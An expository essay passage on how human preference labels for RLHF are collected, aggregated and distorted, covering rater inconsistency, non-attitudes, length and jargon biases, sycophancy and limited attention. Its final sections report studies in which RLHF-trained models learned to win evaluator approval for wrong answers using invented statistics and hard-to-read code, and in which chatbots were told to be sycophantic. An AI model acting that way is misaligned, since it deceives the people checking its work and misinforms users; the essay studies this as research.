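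### From several verdicts to one winner

Three to five people judged each pair. To combine their verdicts, Wang and colleagues gave the grades numbers from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no 0. They discarded any pair that at least one rater had called invalid, and for the rest kept the three grades closest to one another. If those three still differed by more than 2, they discarded the pair. Otherwise they averaged the three and rounded the result. Here is how that works on some made-up grades:

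| Raters' grades | Grades kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1, −1, −3 | 2, 2, 1 | average 1.67, recorded as 2 |
| 2, 2, −1 | all three | they differ by 3, so the pair is discarded |
| 1, 1, −1 | all three | average 0.33, recorded as 0 and left out of training |

In the first row, two of the five raters preferred the other answer, one of them strongly, but the overall grade is a clear "better". If "differed" means the gap between the highest and lowest grade, three grades on both sides of the middle can pass the filter only if each is 1 or −1. Their average then rounds to 0, and Wang and colleagues leave those pairs out of training. So the reward model learns only from pairs whose three remaining raters picked the same answer.

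Wang and colleagues reason that a large disagreement means the task was too subjective or that some raters missed something important. They report very high agreement in the finished dataset, 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and they name the filtering as one of the causes. The figure therefore tells us little about how often people agree before the filtering. Ghafouri and colleagues object that filtering of this kind also removes cases that are genuinely complex. If half the raters want a frank answer and half want a gentle one, nobody has missed anything, but the pair is likely to disappear. (For InstructGPT, a single contractor judged most comparisons, so nobody could have noticed a disagreement.)

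The last step turns each graded comparison into a winner and a loser. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons with the weakest grade and treated all the others as equal. A rater who finds one goldfish poem noticeably neater then affects training as much as a rater who finds the other poem unreadable. The Bradley–Terry formula could recover some of this difference from win rates, since more people would presumably reject an unreadable poem than a slightly untidy one. But this requires several judgments of similar pairs, including those that disagree.

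Wang and colleagues keep some information about the strength of each preference by multiplying the usual penalty for each pair by its grade. A pair graded "much better" then counts three times as much as one graded "slightly better", which assumes that raters all mean the same thing by each grade.

The main designs compare as follows:

| Dataset | Size | Raters | Possible verdicts | Guidance on what is better |
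|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | rankings for about 33,000 prompts | about 40 contractors | a ranking, ties allowed | detailed |
| Anthropic (2022) | about 162,000 comparisons | crowdworkers from two online platforms | eight grades, no tie | brief |
| PRISM (2024) | ratings from 1,500 people | English speakers from many countries | ratings of answers | none |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 comparisons | more than 6,400 specialists and others | six grades, no tie | detailed |
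| Arena (continuing) | grows with each vote | any visitor | a winner or a tie | none |

### AI judges and unpublished practice

Many developers now replace some or all of the raters with a language model, which reads both answers and picks one. UltraFeedback and Nectar, two public datasets from 2023, used GPT-4 this way. Wang and colleagues object that GPT-4 was right only 86% of the time on a standard test of such judgements, and that it tends to favour its own answers. Newer models judge much better. AI labels also cost far less than human ones, and Lambert writes that they work about as well in academic studies.

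Some pairs are labeled without anyone judging which response is better. Lambert's example is a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter G. The developer runs the request once with that condition and once without it, then records the first poem as the winner. A simple program can confirm that the first poem meets the condition.

A label from an AI judge isn't anyone's choice, so it can't reveal a preference in Samuelson's sense. It can at most predict what people would choose, and the prediction is only as good as the human judgements the judge learned from. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most don't define values. It also raises the concern that people may lose ways of contesting the values that go into a model as researchers replace human raters with AI judges and synthetic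 data.

AI companies still want human judgments. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all hiring human specialists to label data, even though they had the strongest models. Lambert writes in the September 2026 version of his textbook that the leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Arena makes money from its visitors' votes. According to Lambert, its annualized revenue reached about $100 million within roughly eight months of when it started selling comparison tests to companies.

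Outsiders don't know what mix of human and AI labels went into the latest models, and they rarely see the instructions given to raters. OpenAI published its full instructions for InstructGPT's raters in 2022 but later deleted them, and Lambert hosts a recovered copy. OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. But without the instructions and the labels, nobody outside the company can check whether raters followed the Model Spec, or whether the models learned that behavior from the raters.

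### Judging for others and choosing for oneself

A shopper's choice of cake over fruit is informative because she eats the cake and goes without the fruit. Now suppose a canteen pays Nora to read strangers' dessert requests and mark which of two dishes suits each request better. She follows several pages of rules, including one to mark the smaller dish whenever two seem equally good. She eats neither dish and never meets the strangers, so her marks don't show that she likes small desserts.

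A paid rater is in the same position. She doesn't receive either answer, so she gives nothing up by rejecting one. She chooses which verdict to submit, and that choice can affect her pay, her place on the project and whatever satisfaction she takes in careful work. If her clicks reveal any preference of hers, it may just be a preference for doing the job as instructed. Ouyang and colleagues similarly write that the instructions, the people who gave them and the fact that the work was paid all influenced the preferences they collected.

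The choices in Anthropic's second dataset do not show what the raters preferred. Bai and colleagues asked raters to provoke the model into harmful replies and, at each turn, to pick the *more harmful* of two replies. They collected about 44,000 of these comparisons. The developers treated the reply that raters did not pick as the better one, which they could do only because they knew what they had asked for. If the choices were taken as revealed preferences, they would show that the raters like abuse and dangerous advice.

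A defender of revealed preference could use Thoma's reply and redescribe the options in the example of the mistaken rater. On this description, the rater chose "the reply that better fits my instructions", and she does prefer to submit that one. This is consistent, but we can't infer from a preference for following instructions what she or anyone else would want from a chatbot.

Other people who compare answers are more like the shopper. An Arena visitor asks her own question, without pay or a rulebook, and can say that she has no preference. But she reads both replies however she votes, so she gives up nothing by choosing one. She may also be testing the chatbots with a riddle whose answer she already knows.

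A user who is offered two replies inside a product has more at stake. ChatGPT sometimes shows two and asks which is better, and image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures at once. Someone who needs a picture for an invitation will send the one she picks to her friends, so her choice is much like a purchase. A choice between text replies is weaker evidence, because the user has already seen both and may click on either just to get on with her work. The two replies can also be hard to tell apart, as they were in an example Lambert was shown.

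### The case for instructed judgement

A developer might reply that the shopper is the wrong analogy. People usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes them poor judges of whether a reply is correct. A user who asks for the capital of Australia may accept Sydney. HelpSteer3's raters could look it up, since Wang and colleagues encouraged them to search the web, and a software engineer can spot a bug that a beginner would paste into a program. An answer can also affect people other than the user who asked, and her choice doesn't reflect their interests.

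I find this reply convincing for questions of fact and for code. It is weaker for the goldfish poem, where the rater has no expertise that the reader lacks. It also depends on raters doing what they were told, and Lambert lists it as an open question whether they follow the instructions or their own values. Bai and colleagues told their raters that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were honest as well as helpful. The raters still often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, which they could have discovered by clicking on them. (Bai and colleagues hadn't expected much fact-checking.)

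The reply also shifts authority from the raters to the people who write their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues count themselves among the people whose preferences InstructGPT follows because they wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

A developer who defends the labels in this way no longer treats them as revealed preferences, since on Samuelson's view choices can be inconsistent with one another but not incorrect. A judgement made under instructions can be wrong, as an examiner's mark can, so the developer needs some way to check it.

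## Whether raters give the same answer twice

The simplest way to check a rater's judgement is to ask for it again. Suppose a rater picks the rhyming goldfish poem on Monday and the looser one on Thursday. Unless something about the two days explains both choices, at least one label is a poor record of any stable value. The reversal is also a problem for a developer who treats choices as the preferences themselves, because the two choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, and choices alone give no reason to count Monday's over Thursday's.

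Few datasets could reveal such a reversal, because developers rarely ask a rater to judge the same pair twice. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that more than 99.9% of prompts in Arena's data had only one vote for a given pair of chatbots.

### Agreement between people, consistency within one

Most projects measure how often different raters agree, which is separate from whether each rater gives the same answer twice. Take the poem in couplets, which wins 70% of the time. That could happen in a large pool where 70% of raters always pick the couplets and the rest always pick the looser poem, or in one where every rater chooses at random, with a 70% chance of picking the couplets. In either pool, two randomly drawn raters agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). But a rater asked twice always repeats the answer in the first pool, and repeats it only 58% of the time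 in the second.

Researchers call these quantities inter-annotator and intra-annotator agreement. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), on human grading of translations, reports both. For agreement between raters, researchers often use a chance-corrected statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement. To find out which of the two pools we have, someone has to ask the same raters the question again, because statistics on agreement between raters can't distinguish the two.

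Raters who disagree with one another can still be consistent with themselves. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two chatbot answers were. Different raters agreed only modestly about similarity of meaning (an alpha of 0.33) and better about similarity of form (0.61). Yet individual raters were highly consistent when they saw the same pair again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, studied one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled what each segment did in the story. Months later, the expert divided the myths in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. A study of one expert can't show how common this is, but the result suggests that a person can be consistent on one part of a task but not another.

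*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking consistency without repeating questions, by looking for cycles in a rater's preferences. But someone might give the same cyclic answers every time, as the person choosing among three flats might. Checking for cycles tests whether a rater's answers fit a ranking, so a retest is still the more direct way to find out whether the rater gives the same answers again.

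### Answers without opinions

Survey researchers ran into this problem long before anyone trained a reward model. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same policy questions asked months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues recount that for many people and many issues, the correlation between the earlier and later answers was close to zero.

Converse thought this was because many of these people had no opinion to report, and he called their answers non-attitudes. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the distribution of answers changes a lot when a survey offers "don't know" as an option. Well-informed people also give them on questions they haven't considered before. For example, a rater may have to choose the better of two chatbot greetings without ever having thought about how warm a greeting should be.

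Non-attitudes, where a rater has no opinion to report, are a bigger problem than ordinary carelessness. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), standard practice treats each label as a noisy sample of one fixed target, so that enough labels will approximate it. In these cases there is no target, and collecting more labels only gives a more precise measurement of how people guess.

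### The greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four kinds:

| Kind of response | What the rater is doing | Typical sign | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | answering without an opinion | different answers to an identical question | exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | forming an opinion on the spot | different answers when the wording changes | ask in a better way |
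| Measurement artifact | misreading the task or the answer | a high score for an obvious failure | fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | reporting a real attitude | the same answer across these tests | train on it |

*Revealed Choices or Stable Values* proposes four tests of consistency. A developer can repeat a question later, reword it, reverse the order of the options, or compare a rater's answers to different questions about the same value.

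*Revealed Choices or Stable Values* applies the first test to PRISM, a dataset in which participants scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. It starts with 136 pairs of near-identical exchanges that the same rater had scored at least 15 points apart. In 44 of these pairs, the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same, yet the scores differed by about 35 points on average.

They then classified the cases by hand and judged 25 to be non-attitudes. One rater had typed "Hello" three times, received the same friendly offer of help each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. They counted 14 cases as constructed preferences. In one of these, a rater gave 87 and later 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the rater had in mind. Another four were measurement artifacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply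 that repeated the prompt. They classified only one case, about a chatbot that agreed with a political statement, as a genuine but unsettled preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because their ratings were inconsistent, so the cases show what inconsistency looks like but not how common it is. The classification also depends partly on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges came out as non-attitudes, as we would expect from that criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

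The greeting's scores could also differ because the rater used the scale differently, even though their opinion of the greeting stayed the same. They might give it 50 because it is nothing special and 100 because nothing is wrong with it. Asking raters to choose between two greetings would avoid this problem, so we can't assume that comparison labels are as unstable as these scores.

### One request in two wordings

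For the second test, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In one pair, both prompts were requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor to dangerous levels. The first involved overriding "boron control systems" while ignoring alarms, and the second involved manipulating "boron levels" while suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater scored the first 100 and the second 0.

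Across the three pairs, 16.7% of 281 responses differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 24% for the reactor prompts, 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in software, and 5% for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives.

The averages for the software questions were nearly identical, at 48 and 49, even though more than a fifth of raters had changed their score by over 30 points. The changes went in both directions and cancelled out, so a developer who looked only at averages would have missed them. For the reactor prompts, the average fell from 80 to 65, so raters tended to find the second wording less harmful. They may have been responding to superficial features, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe, or they may have thought that someone who ignores alarms is more reckless. The second explanation would not make them inconsistent, because rewording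 a prompt tests consistency only if both versions mean the same thing.

The researchers also used four pairs of prompts in which they judged one clearly worse. In 7.9% of 392 responses, the rater scored the worse prompt as less harmful by more than 15 points. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. The analysis excluded people who had failed attention checks, so Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention alone explains such results. Their doubt is reasonable, but a rater can pass an attention check and still lose focus a few prompts later.

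### What a filter removes

If some raters are inconsistent, a developer could simply drop them. Ghafouri and colleagues examined what this would do to the harm scores in PluriHarms. Since the raters hadn't scored any prompt twice, the researchers needed a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped the prompts into themes and calculated, for each rater and theme,

inconsistency ratio = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (average variance of random sets of that rater's scores)

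A ratio well below 1 means the rater scores prompts on the same theme more alike than random prompts. Most raters had an average ratio below 1. The ratios varied smoothly, with no separate cluster of bad raters, and a rater's age, politics, education or personality only weakly predicted them.

The more consistent raters were also stricter. When the researchers split the raters at the median ratio, the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points. The researchers also simulated panels by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50 for harm. On 18.6% of prompts, panels drawn only from the more consistent half reached the opposite verdict from panels drawn from everyone.

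This shows that the filter matters, but not that it removes noise. Imagine two raters who each score a mild and a severe prompt on two themes:

| | Weapons, mild | Weapons, severe | Drugs, mild | Drugs, severe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ben | 10 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 1.5 |

The researchers required at least five prompts per theme, but the principle is the same. Ann judges by topic and counts as perfectly consistent, while Ben judges by how dangerous each request is and gets a ratio worse than random. Yet Ben might give the same four scores a month later. The correlation between consistency and strictness might also reflect this difference, if people who object to a whole topic score everything in it high while others consider each request separately. In that case, the filter would make the chatbot more cautious by removing people like Ben, and the developer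 might mistake a change in values for an improvement in data quality.

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces better reward models. Filtering on real repeats would be fairer to Ben, but it would still remove people who are torn. Suppose ten raters compare a frank answer with a gentle one. Five always choose the frank answer, one always chooses the gentle one, and four are undecided and split evenly. The frank answer wins 70% of the time, which gives a score gap of 0.85. Without the four undecided raters, it wins 83% of the time, and the gap nearly doubles to 1.61. A reward model trained on the filtered data would then overstate how strongly the full group preferred the frank answer.

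### Who should get the kidney?

The best evidence on repeated comparisons comes from moral choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as how many dependent children they had, the years of life they stood to gain, and how much they drank before their diagnosis.

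Participants could take part in up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each within two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features each time to make the repeats harder to recognise. They analysed the answers of the 404 people who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions.

On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison about 6% to 20% of the time. They were steadiest when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and less steady when the advantages were evenly divided. To measure how hard each choice was for a particular person, Keswani and colleagues used a version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

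ln(P(A chosen) / P(B chosen)) = sum over features of weight × (A's value − B's value)

"Revealed Choices or Stable Values" estimates how much weight each person gives each feature, using only the comparisons that weren't repeats. The closer the weighted sum of the differences between two options is to zero, the harder the choice, and people changed their answers more often on hard choices. People who took more features into account also changed their answers more often.

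The researchers then fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions. Predictions tended to agree slightly less when the sessions were further apart in time (a correlation of −0.12). Random answering alone would reduce agreement equally regardless of the time between sessions, so this suggests some people's priorities drifted, though only a little over two weeks.

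Keswani and colleagues also trained systems to predict participants' choices on new comparisons. They compared 147 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively stable with 153 people for whom both were relatively unstable. For models trained on one person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the unstable group. When they trained a language model, GPT-2, on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points. Some of this error is unavoidable. If someone gives their less usual answer one time in five, even a perfect model will get one answer in five wrong. But when they trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors in the unstable group generally increased with time, which constant random noise would not explain.

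So the results give some support to both sides. People repeated their answer at least 80% of the time on average, even on difficult moral trade-offs, far from the near-random answers Converse described. But these people had passed every check and kept coming back. About two-thirds of the 1,227 participants who passed the checks completed fewer than three sessions, and they may have been less consistent.

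### A change of mind, or a tired rater

A developer needs to know why a participant changed an answer. Keswani and colleagues consider the change legitimate if the participant has thought more carefully about what makes an allocation fair, and an AI system should then follow it. The system should ignore a change caused by tiredness or distraction.

Their measure of stability doesn't distinguish the two. It records the share of a person's answers that match the person's most common answer. Consider two people who each see the same comparison ten times:

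Person 1: A A A A B B B B B B
Person 2: A B B A B B A B A B

Both people chose B six times in ten, so both have a stability of 60%. The first person seems to have changed their mind, while the second could be guessing. The order of Nora's answers would help us tell whether her taste in snacks had changed.

Even a lasting change can be ambiguous. Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions and gave more weight to the one that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about by making many choices, in which case their later answers are the better guide. Or they may have grown tired of reading eight facts about every patient, in which case their earlier answers are better, and a system that gives more weight to recent choices would learn their shortcuts. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and they recommend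 asking people for their reasons.

Raters' reasons would help, but people may give reasons for choices they never made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped 200 choices made by 50 raters when asking them to justify those choices, and the raters did not detect 91% of the swaps.

### When three times in four is enough

A defender of comparison data can accept that raters waver, and say that someone who picks the frank answer three times out of four has a real but weak preference for it. The Bradley–Terry model represents this preference as a score gap of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. It would be strange if someone who liked one answer only slightly better chose it every time.

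The kidney study fits this defence, since people changed their answers most often when the options were close. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) fits it too. Ten people compared chatbot answers, then repeated the comparisons three days later. Verdicts of "slightly better" had low consistency, so the researchers used only the "much better" verdicts to test their models.

Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to treating some of the variation as noise but reply that much of it is systematic. Random errors cancel out over many labels, but errors that depend on the wording of a prompt or the design of the task remain, and a reward model can learn them as if they were preferences.

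Nora reliably takes cake at parties and fruit at her desk. If we ask about her choice at three parties and once at her desk, she takes cake 75% of the time. A model with no record of the setting would give her a weak preference for cake, which is wrong for both settings. With three working days and one party, the figure would have been 25%. The defence therefore works only if the variation remains when the setting is held constant.

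A weak preference is also hard to distinguish from no preference. Someone who has a 75% chance of choosing the frank answer each time will give the same answer twice 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Someone tossing a coin will give the same answer twice 50% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 comparisons per rater, which they estimate could add as little as 5% to the cost of labelling. But with 20 repeats, a rater whose preferences are all this weak would match 12.5 times on average, and the coin-tosser 10 times. The number of matches will often differ from these averages by two or more by chance. Twenty repeats can expose a rater who answers at random when the choices are easy, but they can't reliably show whether a particular rater has weak preferences or none.

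### Consistent answers to a different question

A rater can give the same answer on every retest and still mislead the developer by reading "helpful" differently from other raters. When asked which of two replies to a worried student is more helpful, a rater who takes the word to mean informative always picks the detailed revision plan, while one who takes it to mean supportive always picks the reassurance. Repeating the question will show that both are consistent, and measuring their agreement will show that they differ, but the developer can't tell from either result that they understood the question differently.

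Raters can disagree because of steady habits. Four people in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and they agreed only moderately. One chose "neutral" more often than the others did, and another chose "contradiction" most often. They may have had different standards for what counts as a contradiction.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria, or looking for questions that work differently in different groups. For example, a developer could ask raters which reply contains more information and which is more comforting. If two raters agree on both questions but disagree about which reply is more helpful, they must differ in what they mean by "helpful" or in how much they value each quality.

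The developer could find out which by dropping the word "helpful" and asking which reply the student should get. If both raters now choose the reassurance, they disagreed only about what "helpful" meant. If one still chooses the revision plan, they probably disagree about what a good answer should do for a worried student.

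## What raters' choices respond to

Joe takes whichever snack is at the front of the counter, so he would make the same choice again if the counter stayed the same. But if someone told him that he had chosen cake because of where it was, he might want to choose again. A rater's choices can be consistent for a similar reason. Someone who picks the longer of two answers about exercise on Monday and again on Thursday may be treating length as a sign of effort, and might switch on learning that the extra sentences only repeat the others.

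Another rater always picks answers with numbered steps. When we point this out, they say steps are easier to follow, and they keep their choice. To tell an error from something a rater values, we can point out what influenced the choice, or correct any false belief behind it (Hausman's worry about belief), and then ask again. A rater who keeps the choice endorses it. With this method the rater decides what counts as an error, whereas in preference purification the modeller does.

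### Padding, jargon and lists

In ordinary comparison data, longer answers also tend to contain more, so a high win rate for long answers doesn't show that raters like length itself. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) addressed this by changing one feature at a time. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate a feature, such as length, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, because any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

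They made 100 such pairs for each of five features and collected three human verdicts on each pair. They also gave the pairs to four reward models, all trained on one public collection of comparisons. Here is how often the answer with the exaggerated feature won:

| Feature | Majority of three people | Reward models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| List format | about 89% | about 89% |
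| Agreement with the user | about 50% | somewhat lower |

The reward models also chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. Three of the researchers made the human judgments for these pairs because the questions required specialist knowledge, and they knew what the experiment was about. Paid participants in the United States and Britain judged the other pairs.

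People mostly rejected padding and jargon, while the reward models favoured padding and were close to neutral on jargon. But individual raters probably preferred the shorter answer only slightly, and taking the majority of three made that preference look stronger. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement as 1 for a unanimous verdict and two-thirds for a split one, and the length pairs averaged 0.72. Three raters choosing at random would average 0.75, though the comparison is rough because raters could also declare a tie.

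The reward models' preference for jargon may come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. When only one was formatted as a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. An expert's answer to a technical question will often contain technical terms, so raters may have been choosing expertise. A reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward the terms instead.

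The controlled pairs come close to testing whether people endorse these choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature made it more noticeable, and they told participants to look closely at formatting as well as content. Participants chose lists even more often than raters had in the training data. They rejected jargon four times in five, whereas raters had chosen it slightly more than half the time. This suggests that raters would stand by their preference for lists, at least for the short questions in this study, but not their apparent preference for jargon. However, different people judged the two sets of pairs, so we can't say that anyone changed their mind.

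*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2023) reported that answer length was correlated with preference labels. In one of its experiments, as summarized in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a model trained on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange began to write longer and worse answers.

However, a reward model can score longer answers higher even when the labels contain no preference. Wu took Anthropic's comparisons and swapped the winner and loser in a random half of them, which left nothing to learn. The scores of a reward model trained on these labels still tended to rise with length (a rank correlation of 0.39, where 1 would mean that longer answers always scored higher). A developer who finds that a reward model gives long answers higher scores should therefore check the raters' choices before concluding that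 the raters prefer long answers.

The controlled pairs don't settle whether raters like length for its own sake. GPT-4o was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else, so participants were rejecting padding. A rater who picks a long answer to a question about mortgages may want the detail, and would then presumably keep the choice after being told that the answer was long. But if they picked it because they assumed a long answer must be thorough, they need to be told whether it was.

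### Being agreed with

A chatbot is sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them when an independent judgement would serve them better. The best-known early evidence that comparison data encourage sycophancy comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023). *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites it as evidence that raters can favour answers that agree with the user even when those answers are no more truthful. Sharma and colleagues' experiments with human participants call for more caution because, as Wen and colleagues point out, the model in those experiments was explicitly instructed to deceive people.

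In the later experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people showed no clear preference for agreement. Human raters chose the more agreeable answer about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it 75–85% of the time. But the raters were judging pairs of replies to opinions the researchers had generated, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", rather than to their own. People may still prefer replies that agree with opinions they express themselves.

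Naveed and Fain studied people who talked to the chatbot themselves. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions. Each of the 200 participants discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become the standard, with one version and then rated it.

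Participants rated the accurate version lowest. On a five-point scale, they gave it 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. They gave it 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. But in a separate test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accurate version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

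This doesn't mean that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. The policy questions had no answer key, and the participants never saw the accuracy test. Each participant also rated only one version instead of comparing two. The instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its readiness to disagree, so participants may have minded its tone more than the disagreement. If so, their ratings reflect a wish for courtesy, which most people would defend.

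Participants also didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already quite agreeable.

We could separate the explanations by having the chatbot express the same disagreement in a blunt and a warm tone. If the warm version gets good ratings, people wanted courtesy. If both get poor ratings, we could tell participants how each version did on the accuracy test and ask them to rate both again. Many might change their ratings, since Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness most often as a quality they wanted from AI. But neither the survey nor the ratings show what people would do after learning that the pleasant assistant abandons correct answers so easily.

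### Differences that take effort to see

Some differences between answers are large but hard to notice. Economists use the term "rational inattention" for people who spend only as much effort on a choice as it seems to be worth. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, builds this idea into the Bradley–Terry formula:

ln(P(A chosen) / P(B chosen)) = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

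The "value" of an answer is what the rater would think of it after weighing everything relevant. Attention is a number, zero or higher, that can differ from pair to pair. The default covers influences unrelated to value, such as a habit of picking the second answer. When a rater doesn't look closely enough, a real difference counts for less than it should. The formula describes this effect without tracking which sentences the rater reads.

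Suppose two answers differ in value by 2 because one misses a dangerous interaction between two medicines. With attention at 1 and no default, raters pick the safer answer 88% of the time. If the interaction is hard to spot and attention falls to 0.1, they pick it 55% of the time. A standard reward model trained on those 55% choices scores the two answers as almost equally good.

If attention were equally low for every pair, all the gaps would shrink in proportion and the ranking would survive. The trouble starts when some differences are easier to see than others. Xing gives an example with three answers whose values are 2, 1 and 0. We can imagine that A is terse but contains the warning about the medicines, B is clear and well organised but lacks it, and C is terse and useless. Raters easily see that B beats C, but A and C look much alike. With 1,000 comparisons of each pair, one version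 of the example gives these results:

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 599 | 599 | 1,198 |
| B | 401 | – | 881 | 1,282 |
| C | 401 | 119 | – | 520 |

When every pair comes up equally often, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores rank the answers by total wins, so B ranks first. But A is the best answer, and most raters chose it over B when comparing the two. The fitted ranking is wrong even though no pair had a majority for the worse answer.

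More labels would measure the win rates more precisely but wouldn't help explain them. A 55% win rate could come from a small difference in quality that raters reliably noticed, a large difference they often missed, or no difference and a slight habit of picking the second answer. Even a developer who knew how much attention raters were paying and could rule out such habits would need about 100 times as many labels to tell which answer is better if attention fell to a tenth of its previous level.

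Xing looked for signs of limited attention in votes from Chatbot Arena. If each chatbot has a single score, the score gaps around any loop of three or more chatbots should cancel out. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots, the gaps were further from cancelling out than chance would explain (p = 0.008). The misfit was small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Pooling many voters and prompts can also produce loops that don't cancel out, as it did with the three raters who ranked cake, fruit and crisps differently. The votes are therefore consistent with limited attention but not strong evidence for it.

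Attention is easier to see in a laboratory task in which twenty-five people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the right answer, so Xing could measure how strongly each person's choices responded to the same difference in closeness. The strongest response was six times the weakest. People also took about 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Annotation platforms usually record such times and could release them. However, judging angles isn't much like judging answers, and a slow choice between two poems could mean that they are equally good or that the rater enjoyed reading them.

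In this model, the value of an answer is whatever the rater would conclude after full deliberation, so low attention produces errors by definition. That definition is plausible for the medicines, where anyone who noticed the warning would want it in the answer. But raters may not reach a conclusion about the two goldfish poems even after full deliberation, just as SuperReasoner couldn't rank the cake and the fruit despite having all the facts about them.

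### Wrong answers that win approval

People skimp on checking. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who corrected AI-suggested labels showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors, which saved them work. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), some evaluators gave good scores to chatbot answers with mediocre references, and their overall impression of an answer seemed to affect their scores more than the criteria did.

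Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes this worse. For a reading task, they trained a model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and to argue for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. For a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests. This is how often they approved outputs that were wrong:

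| Task and training signal | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks themselves. On the reading questions, the trained model backed wrong answers with more coherent arguments and invented statistics. Its programs were harder to read, and faulty ones often passed the few simple tests the students wrote.

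Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's training. On the reading task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they couldn't reward a correct answer except by luck. The model being trained usually saw only the start of the passage, which wasn't enough to answer the question in about 86–88% of cases, so it could learn little except how to sound right.

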